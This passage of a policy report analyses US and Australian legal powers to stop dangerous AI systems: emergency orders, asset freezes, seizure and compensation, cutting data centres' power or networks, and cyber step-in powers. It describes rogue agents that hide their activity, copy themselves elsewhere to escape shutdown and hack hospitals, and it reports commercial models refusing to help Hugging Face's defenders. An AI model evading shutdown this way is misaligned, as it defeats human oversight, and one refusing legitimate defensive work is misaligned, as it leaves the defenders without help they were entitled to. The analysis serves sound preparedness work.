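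An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, notes that some agencies believe they can compel companies to make things they do not ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly in the act, and it did not. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a magistrate judge in New York refused to support, though the FBI relied on a weaker statute. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts regard a developer's training choices as expression, which is unsettled.

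The same distinction could matter within hours of a major AI incident. In July, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's defenders analyse an attack on the company. A government in that position might demand a version of a model without the safeguards. OpenAI already had such a version for its own tests, so the government could argue that it was asking for an existing product. OpenAI could answer that it had never offered that version for sale. No court has settled the question.

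The Pentagon changed course and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate legal authorities. This was nearly the opposite of seizure, because it restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their work for the Pentagon. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that it is difficult to call a company a supply-chain risk while claiming that its technology is essential to national defence.

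Anthropic sued in two courts and has so far won in one. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, concluding that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, and rejected the company's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. Judge Lin's ruling was still in effect that day, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

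These rulings suggest that some judges will defer to the Pentagon's assessment of a security risk even when nobody has died, and more might do so after a disaster, but they do not decide what the DPA would allow. The appeals court ruled seven months after Hegseth's first threat. A company facing a DPA order would probably have to comply under protest, since refusal can be a crime, and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. Other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

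### Freezing foreign property

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the usual basis for freezing assets. The Institute for Law & AI counts 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act, and presidents relied on IEEPA, alone or as the main statute, in 65 of them. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes at least in substantial part from outside the United States. The government can then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or its nationals.

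The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) could be useful if foreign hackers had stolen a model and rented chips in Texas to run it. The government could freeze their accounts and forbid the cloud provider to serve them. It might not need to declare a new emergency, because President Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and President Biden later relied on that declaration when he ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers. But a freeze would not let officials use the chips. IEEPA permits confiscation only when the country is engaged in armed hostilities or under attack, and only of property belonging to foreigners involved in the attack. IEEPA would not help if an American company's model malfunctioned in an American hospital.

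IEEPA exempts informational materials, and the Institute for Law & AI considers it uncertain whether this exemption covers a transfer of model weights. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on the exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that weights are a file of numbers that people publish and study like other data. The government would reply that nobody reads them and that their purpose is to make a computer do something. If the developer won, the president could freeze a foreign laboratory's bank account but could not use IEEPA to stop the laboratory from receiving the weights.

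The Supreme Court does not accept every broad reading of IEEPA. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it held by six votes to three that the statute does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed duties of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. The American Society of International Law's account of the ruling highlights that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax.

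The ruling does not affect ordinary freezes, since IEEPA was written to let presidents block foreign transactions. It would be more of an obstacle to a president who claimed that a general power to "regulate" transactions let him manage an American data centre because some of its customers were foreign. Rozenshtein thinks the ruling also weakens ambitious uses of the DPA because of the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims vast authority. That may overstate the ruling's force, because only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of the opinion based on that doctrine. TechNews' *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs* describes that part as a plurality. The other three justices in the majority reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way.

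### Taking possession

The leading case on physical seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, so President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. On 2 June, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the seizure was unlawful. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the president needed authority from a statute or the Constitution and had it from neither. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize industries in labour disputes.

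Judges now rely more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who measured a president's power by what Congress has done. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where whether he has the power may depend on events. Jackson placed the steel seizure in a third category, where the president acts against the will of Congress. The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb", because he has only his own constitutional powers, less any that Congress holds over the same subject.

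In 1952 the DPA had a title that let the government requisition property under set procedures. The Truman administration admitted that it had not followed those procedures and called them too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let the title lapse in 1953. A president who wanted to occupy a data centre today might argue that the surviving power to allocate "facilities" is enough to authorise it. If that argument succeeded, the president would be in Jackson's strongest position. The owner could persuasively reply that the original act dealt with allocation and requisition in separate titles, so allocation presumably did not include taking possession. It is less clear whether Congress forbade requisition by letting the power lapse. If a court treated the lapse as silence, the seizure would fall in the zone of twilight, where a catastrophe would strengthen the government's case.

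Some narrower powers remain. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain compulsory orders for military supplies. The Act refers to "articles or materials", so it fits a chip factory better than a company that sells answers from a model. A wartime and emergency provision in the Communications Act of 1934 could arguably cover networked computers, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that courts would accept this reading.

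State governors may have clearer legal authority to seize computers than the president does. California's emergency law lets the governor commandeer private property during a declared state of emergency, and requires the state to pay its reasonable value. Texas has a similar law. Both states have large data centres, and many leading AI companies are based in California. California's law exempts newspapers, news agencies and broadcasters but does not mention AI services, although people increasingly get their news from them. A governor's order applies only within the state, but a model can run on computers in several states at once.

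Even a lawful takeover might achieve less than the government hoped. Sawyer could keep the steel managers in place because they knew how to run a mill. An AI company depends on a fairly small number of engineers, who could still resign after a seizure. A rated order leaves them working for their usual employer, which is another reason to prefer it.

### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. For a temporary taking, courts usually start from the rent the property would have earned on the open market. If the government took a cluster of 10,000 chips for 30 days, the owner would lose 7.2 million chip-hours (10,000 × 24 × 30). At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the owner would receive $21.6 million. If the owner usually rented out only 80% of the cluster, the government might argue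 for about $17.3 million.

Either sum is small for a federal government in a catastrophe, but rent may not cover the whole loss. During the Second World War, the army took over a laundry in Omaha, and its customers had to go elsewhere. The Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry* (1949) that the owners could seek compensation for the lost customers as well as the rent. A cloud company could make the same claim if its clients moved to a competitor during the 30 days and did not come back. It probably could not claim a price driven up by the government's own emergency demand, because the Court excluded that kind of increase in another 1949 case, about a tugboat.

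The clients would be in a worse position. In 1918, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a buyer called Omnia lost a valuable contract. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. A start-up whose rented chips went to a government project would probably get nothing either, unless its contract with the cloud provider offered a refund.

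Compensation law may also encourage the government to shut down a facility rather than use it. In 1942, federal officials ordered gold mines to close so that the miners would move to more useful work. The mine owners sued, and in *Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government had not taken their property, because it had not occupied or used the mines. By that reasoning, the government might owe $21.6 million for using a cluster for a month but nothing for ordering the owner to switch it off.

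## Can the authorities cut off an AI system's electricity or network?

A shutdown order works only if the owner of the machines obeys it. If the owner refuses, or has lost control of the machines, officials might try to cut the electricity or the network connection. In the United States, they have no quick and lawful way to do this to a single data centre. Their main powers over the grid and the networks come from laws Congress passed in the 1930s to deal with power shortages and wars.

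*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, examines what would happen if the government had to stop an AI system tomorrow by cutting its power. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so fast enough. The paper covers only loss of control, in the broad sense used by Somani and colleagues. It leaves out misuse and ordinary malfunctions because officials can order the system's owner to act in those cases. That exclusion seems too broad, since a thief running a stolen model is unlikely to obey an order either, and a power cut might be just as useful against him.

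### Six steps to the plug

Colgan and colleagues place grid disconnection last in a series of six escalating responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords and keys | Developer, cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
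| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the facility | Internet carriers, exchange points, the data centre's landlord | Many private companies have to act, and one missed connection may be enough to keep the system online |
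| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

The first four steps depend mostly on private companies. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI overhauled its response system and is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Automation would help prevent delays like the one in June, when OpenAI's staff received an alert but let the test continue. It would not stop copies on machines that OpenAI does not control. The ladder also leaves out the victim, although in July Hugging Face itself detected the intruders and shut them out.

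Officials would need the sixth step only if the earlier ones had failed. The developer might be unable to act, or might refuse to for commercial or legal reasons. Its monitoring and credentials might be compromised. People might also take too long to agree that they had lost control. Colgan and colleagues warn against treating these failures as independent, because a capable system working against its operators could cause several of them at once.

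### An agent on rented machines

The white paper's main example is a moderately dangerous AI system that is running in an identifiable place and that no developer can switch off. Colgan and colleagues chose this case over a threat to civilisation because, they reason, officials facing such a threat might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. That is plausible, though people would also most need the law's protection then.

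A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. It runs the agent on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies keep their machines. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the original developer no control over the agent or the hardware. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins to extract payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

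The second and third steps have now failed, because nobody has a full list of the agent's accounts and the developer cannot reach it. Much then depends on the data centre's operator, who could switch off one tenant's machines and leave the others running. A firm that accepted the evidence against its agent would have good reason to ask for this. But a firm that trusted its own records, which showed nothing wrong, might not believe the accusation, and an operator who cut off a customer because of an outsider's claim could expect a lawsuit.

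If the companies will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is the courts. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side, if the applicant shows that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Such an order normally lasts no more than 14 days before the judge must hear both sides or extend it. This is a much better safeguard than Anthropic had in June, when the export order took effect with no hearing and no end date. But going to court takes time, and Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) reports a concern in the paper that the agent could copy itself elsewhere while officials were still getting and carrying out a disconnection order.

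Colgan and colleagues describe several further ways a power cut could fail. Officials might not be able to locate the agent. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the large training centres. The data centre might also have its own generators. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. And no institution has a clear legal duty or procedure for this kind of disconnection. A utility can physically open a switch, but it generally has a duty to serve its customers and may disconnect them only on recognised grounds, such as unpaid bills or a danger to the electrical system. Those grounds do not normally include harm that a customer's software causes to people elsewhere.

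The paper also acknowledges a limit that no change in the law would remove. Some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. If an agent can re-establish itself faster than officials can find it and issue an order, cutting off its electricity or network access probably won't work.

### Why emergency power orders keep data centres running

The federal government issues emergency orders to the electricity industry under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, and it can do so very quickly. The section's main wording has not changed since 1935. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* explains that the energy secretary can order temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity as he judges best in an emergency. The emergency may be a war, a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel, water or equipment, or "other causes".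 A government lawyer might argue that "other causes" includes a runaway AI system, though that would be an ambitious reading.

The Energy Department has used the section to keep power flowing. Between 2000 and 1 October 2026, it issued orders in response to 39 events, 23 of which were hurricanes, heatwaves, winter storms and other weather. Most of the rest were shortages of power plants or transmission lines. One order was in effect for only four hours on each of two days, and renewals kept another in force for almost two years.

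The energy secretary, Chris Wright, used the power in October 2026. PJM, the company that runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, expected high demand while many generators and power lines were out of service for maintenance. It applied for help on 11 October, and Wright issued an order the next day that was in force from 13 to 16 October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026). The order allowed PJM to direct backup generators to run as a last resort, before or during the most serious level of grid alert, when PJM may have to cut off customers.

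Backup generators normally belong to customers, and data centres have many of them. The department's announcement did not mention data centres, but Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reported that the order allowed "large-load customers" to be moved to backup power. An earlier order, issued to PJM in May, explicitly covered backup generation "at data centers and other major facilities", according to the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). Utility Dive's *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads* (2026) explained that PJM could curtail grid power to data centres with backup generation before resorting to rolling blackouts for everyone else.

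The government can authorise a grid operator to take data centres off the grid within a day or two. But these orders are meant to free electricity for other customers, and the computers keep running on their own generators. To stop an AI system, the secretary would have to order the generators to stay off too. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department does not appear to have tested the section by ordering any generator to reduce its output or stop. It is also unclear how much customers have used their backup generators under these orders.

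The legal trigger is another obstacle. The Department of Energy's *DOE Emergency Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) says that Wright declared an emergency in May because of a sudden increase in demand, shortages of electricity and generating facilities, and "other causes". An AI system that is robbing hospitals causes none of these shortages. Switching off a large data centre would leave the grid with more spare electricity, but an official could not honestly give that as the reason for the order.

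A recent court ruling makes it harder to read the act broadly. The department had repeatedly ordered a coal plant in Michigan to stay open beyond its planned retirement in May 2025. In September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington threw out one of those orders, holding that the act covers only "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response by DOE in particular". An AI system that was attacking the grid might meet this test. Colgan and colleagues' agent has broken into some utilities, so the government could at least argue this. But it would need evidence of a threat to the power supply, not just to the utilities' bank accounts.

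The Michigan case also shows that a legal limit may do little to slow a determined department. More than a year passed between the first order for the plant and the court's ruling. In November, the department issued a seventh order, which runs until 12 February 2027. The owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). A data centre operator who received a dubious order to shut down might eventually win in court, but long after the outage had ended.

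### What the president can close under section 706

Cutting the network connection would leave the computers running but might stop them from harming anyone outside the building. Carriers can cut the connection voluntarily. To compel them, the president would probably rely on section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which applies more clearly to communications equipment than to computers in general.

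The section has separate rules for radio and wire. The president may close radio stations, or let a government department use them, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency. He must also judge the step necessary for national security or defence. A major AI incident could easily meet these conditions. Radio stations today would arguably include mobile phone masts and satellite terminals.

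For wire communications, which include cables, the president must first proclaim a war or a threat of war involving the United States. He may then close facilities, remove their equipment or put them under government control. The power ends no later than six months after the war or threat is over, and owners are entitled to just compensation if the government uses their facilities. Data centres depend mainly on cables, so the president has the weaker power over their most important connection. If an American company's model escaped from an American laboratory with no foreign state involved, officials might be tempted to describe the incident as a threat of war, but they would struggle to justify it.

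President Franklin Roosevelt used the section after the attack on Pearl Harbor to give a defence communications board authority over radio stations, and amateur operators had to go off the air. Congress added the power over wire communications in January 1942. It had in mind telephone exchanges and telegraph offices run by a few companies, whereas an internet connection can pass through many networks and change its route in seconds. Colgan and colleagues call the legal powers to compel disconnection ill-suited, untested, or both.

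In 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a bill that would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency and impose measures on the most critical infrastructure, using the least disruptive means feasible. The measures would have lasted 30 days at a time, and a committee amendment required Congress's approval to extend them beyond 120 days. The sponsors pointed out that the president's existing power under section 706 was broader and cruder. Opponents called the bill an internet kill switch, and it never reached a vote in the full Senate.

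The senators introduced a second bill in February 2011 that denied the president any authority to shut down the internet. Egypt's government had just cut off internet access across almost the whole country during mass protests, so it was a bad time to propose emergency powers over networks, and this bill also failed. Opponents had blocked a new power that would have had time limits, but the older power, which had much vaguer conditions, stayed in force.

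An owner who agrees to disconnect a network doesn't need emergency powers to do it. In August 2011, the San Francisco area's transit agency switched off mobile phone service in some of its underground stations for about three hours to hinder a planned protest. The agency controlled the equipment, so it didn't need a presidential proclamation. Voluntary disconnection might be the fastest way to isolate a dangerous AI system, but the San Francisco case shows that it can also restrict speech without a statutory trigger or a judge's approval.

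### RAND on shutting down the internet

Closing one building's connections does not stop an AI system if copies of it are running in many countries. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do in such a case, acting alone, at short notice and with global reach, if the system threatened the survival of the government or of people on a large scale. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres.

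One approach is to interfere with routing, the system that directs data between networks. The government would need to control nearly all of the largest backbone providers at once, and most are probably based outside the United States. Automated monitoring would likely detect and undo the disruption.

Vermeer thinks disabling the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, might be easier. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Local copies of the records would keep most things working at first, but after about a day, most lookups would probably fail. However, people need names far more than computers do. A capable AI system might manage without them, so the measure could cut off the public while leaving the AI system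 online.

The remaining approach is to disable the internet's physical infrastructure. More than 1,000 exchange points connect the world's networks, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Satellites, connections within countries and private links between large companies would still carry some of it. A more complete disconnection would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous international agreement. Vermeer considers it infeasible with today's infrastructure.

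Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would still have to organise the search for every copy, and its removal, without the internet. Hospitals, banks, emergency services and the armed forces would be trying to cope with the same outage. Vermeer does not estimate how many people the outage would harm, but a government would need very good evidence about the AI system before it could conclude that the shutdown was the lesser danger.

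Vermeer's other two options are no more reassuring. Nuclear explosions in space could produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics, but it might take about 150 of them to reach a tenth of the world's land at high strength. Buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers could mistake the operation for a first strike. Specialised AI programs might hunt for the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer finds this option relatively more promising, but it is still speculative, and these programs might also escape control.

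Vermeer suggests that if officials could identify specific targets, they might cut power to a cluster of data centres or a region instead of using a nuclear pulse. This would do less damage, but a regional cut could still cause enormous disruption in the wrong place. Vermeer cites an estimate that data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, handled 50% to 70% of all internet traffic in 2016. If the figure is still close to that, a long power cut there that also defeated the backup generators would come close to an internet shutdown.

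### What happens to people when the internet goes off

No government has shut down the internet to stop an AI system, but many have done it for other reasons. The digital rights group Access Now and its partners counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, including 85 in Myanmar and 84 in India. Governments often cite public safety, and they impose shutdowns during armed conflicts, protests, elections and school examinations. The count includes mobile-only and regional cuts and blocks on particular services, so most of these events were much smaller than anything Vermeer describes.

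Research gives little reason to think that network shutdowns calm a crisis. The political scientist Jan Rydzak studied protests in India and found in 2019 that shutdowns were followed by more violence, while their effect on peaceful protest was unclear. He argued that peaceful protest needs more coordination than violence does, so people who cannot communicate may turn to violence. Anita Gohdes found in 2015 that the Syrian government's forces killed significantly more people during its network shutdowns. Neither study can fully separate the effect of the shutdown from that of the surrounding unrest or military offensive. Both also concern shutdowns aimed at people, and a dangerous AI system would not respond to a blackout as a crowd does. But a shutdown aimed at an AI system would still cut residents off from news, relatives and evidence of what officials were doing.

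The economic cost is easier to estimate. In 2016, the consultancy Deloitte estimated that a one-day internet shutdown in a highly connected country would cost $23.6 million for every 10 million people. For about 340 million Americans, this comes to roughly $800 million a day (34 × $23.6 million). The cost would almost certainly be higher now, because much more everyday work, payment and medical care depends on remote servers. Even at the 2016 rate, a two-week national shutdown would cost over $11 billion, not counting any deaths that occurred because people could not call an ambulance.

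India's Supreme Court has set some of the clearest limits on internet shutdowns. In August 2019, the Indian government cut off communications in Jammu and Kashmir as it ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the shutdown because journalists could not do their work. In January 2020, the court ruled in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* that the constitution protects speech and business online. Restrictions must be proportionate, and the government may not suspend internet service indefinitely. It must also publish its orders so that people can challenge them, and a committee must review each suspension at least every seven days.

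After an AI incident, these rules would at least require officials who feared dormant copies to justify each further week of closure in public. But the ruling does not bind American courts, and it was of limited help to Bhasin because the judges told the government to review its orders but did not restore service. High-speed mobile internet did not return throughout the region until February 2021. Four years after the judgment, India was near the top of Access Now's count, which suggests that the rules have not constrained officials much.

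### When a narrow cut-off is possible

A narrow cut-off is possible when investigators know which machines run the system, those machines are in a few places within the country, and the system cannot quickly move. The operator must also be able to isolate the machines and their backup power from other tenants' equipment. Switching off their racks is then better than disconnecting the building from the grid, because it leaves other customers online and does not start the backup generators, as a power cut would. If the operator refuses, a judge can order the same step.

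Disconnecting the whole building might be justified if nobody could tell which machines were involved. The government would then have to deal with the backup generators and network carriers as well as the electric utility, and other tenants would lose their services. A hospital that keeps its records system in the building would need to be able to run it elsewhere before officials cut the power. Otherwise, disconnecting even one building may put patients at risk.

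Once copies of an AI system have spread to unknown machines or other countries, officials usually have to choose between local action that will miss some copies and a broad shutdown that probably will too. In exercises run by Smith and colleagues, participants thought that an effective response to widely spread rogue agents might be nearly impossible. They also wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting by itself. In a real incident, officials would be under legal pressure to decide early who was responsible, because the president can close cables only if there is a war or a threat of one. Blaming the wrong party could therefore give the president the broadest power over networks when officials understood the attack least.

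Gruetzemacher argues that if people could never regain control, the only useful preparation is to invest now in systems that would be hard for a rogue AI to attack. If people could regain control, planning could make the narrow option available more often. Data centre operators could record which tenants provide essential services, and test whether they can isolate one customer's machines without affecting the rest. Vermeer thinks that coordination before a crisis could allow local and national responses instead of a single drastic act. Colgan and colleagues say that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. The AI Kill Switch Act could settle who gives the order, but someone would still have to find the right machines and know how to turn off their generators.

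## How have governments intervened in private computers during cyber emergencies?

Someone with access to a data centre's machines can delete a single program, whereas cutting the power stops them all. Governments facing serious cyberattacks have looked for lawful ways to get that access. Australia's step-in power lets the state act directly on a company's systems when the company cannot or will not. In the United States, the FBI has used court warrants to delete malicious code from other people's computers, and a regulator has ordered pipeline companies to change their own systems.

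### Australia's step-in power

In 2021, the Australian Parliament added emergency powers to its *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, which covers essential services such as electricity, banking, ports, food supply and data storage. Mike Pezzullo, then head of the Home Affairs department, had said he wanted the powers "tonight". According to InnovationAus, he explained that existing law stopped the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber defence agency, from using its full capabilities on infrastructure networks. iTnews' *Cyber incident takeover powers reintroduced to parliament* reported that technology companies called the takeover powers "unworkable".

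The home affairs minister must personally decide to use the powers. The minister must be satisfied that an incident has affected, or probably will affect, a critical asset, that it carries a material risk of serious harm to the country's stability, defence or security, and that no existing regulatory system could deal with it. If a declared national emergency covers the incident, the minister does not have to find a risk of serious harm. The minister may then authorise the department's secretary to intervene at three levels.

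At the lowest level, the secretary can demand information that would help the government decide whether to use stronger powers. The demand must be proportionate and technically feasible. A company cannot refuse because the answer might incriminate it, but prosecutors generally cannot use the answer as evidence against it.

The secretary can also direct a company to do or stop doing something. The minister must first find that the company is "unwilling or unable" to take all reasonable steps itself, and that the direction is necessary, proportionate and feasible. Disobeying can lead to two years in prison. The company normally has 24 hours to comment on a draft, unless the delay would defeat the purpose.

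At the highest level, the Signals Directorate acts on the company's systems itself. The minister must first conclude that a direction to the company would not work, and the prime minister and the defence minister must agree. The same 24-hour consultation applies, with the same exception. The Directorate's staff may then analyse computers, install software, alter or delete data and programs, disconnect machines from a network, or take them away. They can enter business premises without the owner's consent, and police may use reasonable force against property but not against people.

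The Act forbids the Directorate from using an intervention to intercept communications or to attack whoever caused the incident. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, and the minister must revoke it sooner if it is no longer needed. The minister can issue an identical one as soon as it expires. The Act does not limit the number of renewals and only requires the minister to consider how many there have already been.

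Most outside checks come afterwards. The minister must send each authorisation to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, a watchdog, within 48 hours, and the secretary must report on the incident to a parliamentary committee. Lander & Rogers, an Australian law firm, notes that companies cannot challenge these decisions under the country's main judicial review statute. They could still go to the High Court under the constitution, but that is harder and more expensive. The Directorate's staff are immune from civil and criminal proceedings.

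No minister is publicly known to have sent the Directorate into an unwilling company's network. The powers were already law in September and October 2022, when hackers stole customer records from the telephone company Optus and the health insurer Medibank. Clare O'Neil, then the home affairs minister, later called the law "bloody useless" in those attacks, according to UNSW's *Australia to overhaul cyber security laws* (2023). By the time officials got involved, the thieves had the data, and entering the companies' networks would not have brought it back.

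The Australian Parliament's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* bill of 2024, since enacted, extended the information and direction powers from cyber incidents to serious incidents of any kind. A direction can now require one company to give personal information to another, if the minister responsible for privacy agrees. For example, a telephone company might have to tell banks whose identity documents were stolen. The Directorate's own power still covers only cyber incidents.

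Because of that restriction, if AI software misread demand and destabilised the power grid, the minister could order the utility to switch it off but probably could not send in the Directorate, since nobody had gained unauthorised access. In July 2026 the Department of Home Affairs' *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026) proposed widening the definition of a cyber incident. The new definition would cover cyber-related harm caused by an authorised AI system that someone has compromised or manipulated, or that is "materially uncontrolled". It would still exclude ordinary model errors and outages.

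The department says the other conditions for intervention would not change. Bloch, Rountree and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoCI Act 2.0*, an analysis by the law firm Allens, that the new definition would still lower the threshold for government intervention. They are right in practice, because intervention requires a cyber incident and more events would count as one. They also point out that it will be hard to tell an uncontrolled system from a malfunctioning one in real time. If it was unclear, a minister who wanted to intervene would have a reason to call the system uncontrolled.

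According to So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026), a rogue OpenAI agent hacked a database of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the government announced an AI safety regulator in November. The prime minister's department (PM&C) examined the government's readiness in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The affected agency, Services Australia, is part of the government, so nobody needed a power to enter a private network. The Act would probably have been little use against the agent, because directions under it go to companies connected with the affected asset, not to the agent's foreign developer.

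### The FBI's warrants to delete malicious code

In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that many organisations use to run their own email servers. They reached email accounts in at least 30,000 American organisations and 250,000 worldwide, according to SDxCentral (2021). On many servers they left a web shell, a small piece of code that serves as a back door. Microsoft released fixes in March, but these did not remove web shells already installed. Thousands of owners removed the web shells from their servers, but hundreds did not.

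A federal magistrate judge in Houston issued the FBI a warrant to remove some of the remaining web shells, the back doors hackers had installed on Microsoft Exchange servers. Hunton's *Court Authorizes FBI to Remove Web Shells from Compromised Microsoft Exchange Servers* (2021) describes how agents sent a command through each web shell that caused the server to delete it. They kept a copy as evidence. Sheridan's *FBI Operation Remotely Removes Web Shells From Exchange Servers* (2021) reports that the operation covered the web shells of only one early hacking group. The FBI did not fix the underlying flaw or look for anything else the hackers had installed, so an owner could still be at risk afterwards.

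The legal basis was Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. A magistrate can normally authorise searches only within one court district. Since December 2016, the rule has also let a magistrate authorise remote searches elsewhere if technology conceals the computer's location or if the investigation concerns hacking that has damaged computers in five or more districts. Without that change, the FBI might have needed a separate warrant in every district where it found an infected server.

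The server owners did not know about the FBI's operation beforehand. Breaking Defense's *DOJ Reveals Secret FBI Op To Clean Exchange Servers* (2021) reports that prosecutors asked the court to unseal the warrant once the operation was over, so that they could tell the people affected. Rule 41 requires only reasonable efforts to notify an owner and allows electronic notice. The FBI planned to email owners whose addresses were public and to ask internet providers to notify the rest. Some owners may have missed the message or mistaken it for a scam.

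Critics had objected to this use of Rule 41 before it happened. Senator Ron Wyden tried to block the 2016 change because it would let one judge authorize the government to hack huge numbers of computers, including those of victims. The Exchange owners were not suspects, and no one represented them before the judge. The rule also refers to searching computers and seizing or copying information, not to repairing a victim's machine. Prosecutors treat deletion as a kind of seizure, which is reasonable when the FBI deletes a tool left by an intruder but would be much harder to accept if it wanted to delete software that the owner had chosen to install.

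The secrecy is easier to defend. Announcing the deletion in advance could have prompted the hackers to use their remaining back doors or install new ones. Microsoft and the government had also publicly warned the owners for weeks, and the deletion was narrow.

Later operations went further. In 2022 the FBI removed Russian military malware called Cyclops Blink from firewall devices and changed the owners' settings to close the ports that the hackers had used to manage the devices. In the winter of 2023–24 it deleted Chinese malware from hundreds of small routers and blocked reinfection, though restarting the router would undo the block. Between August 2024 and January 2025 it used nine warrants to remove another Chinese program, PlugX, from about 4,250 American computers. Such operations looked exceptional in 2021 but have become fairly routine, with a judge approving each one.

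### The pipeline directives

On 7 May 2021, ransomware hit the business computers of Colonial Pipeline. The company stopped delivering fuel to much of the US East Coast for six days, and drivers rushed to buy petrol. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which regulates pipeline security as well as running airport checks, had until then relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines.

The TSA issued its first mandatory directive about three weeks after the attack. It told operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and assess their weaknesses. A much more demanding directive followed on 19 July. According to a notice in the Federal Register, the July directive required operators to have a plan for responding to an intrusion and a yearly review by an outside party. The notice also says the law lets the TSA issue emergency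 directives without notice or public comment. The law firm DWT (2021) reported that the agency's penalty policy allowed fines of up to $11,904 per violation.

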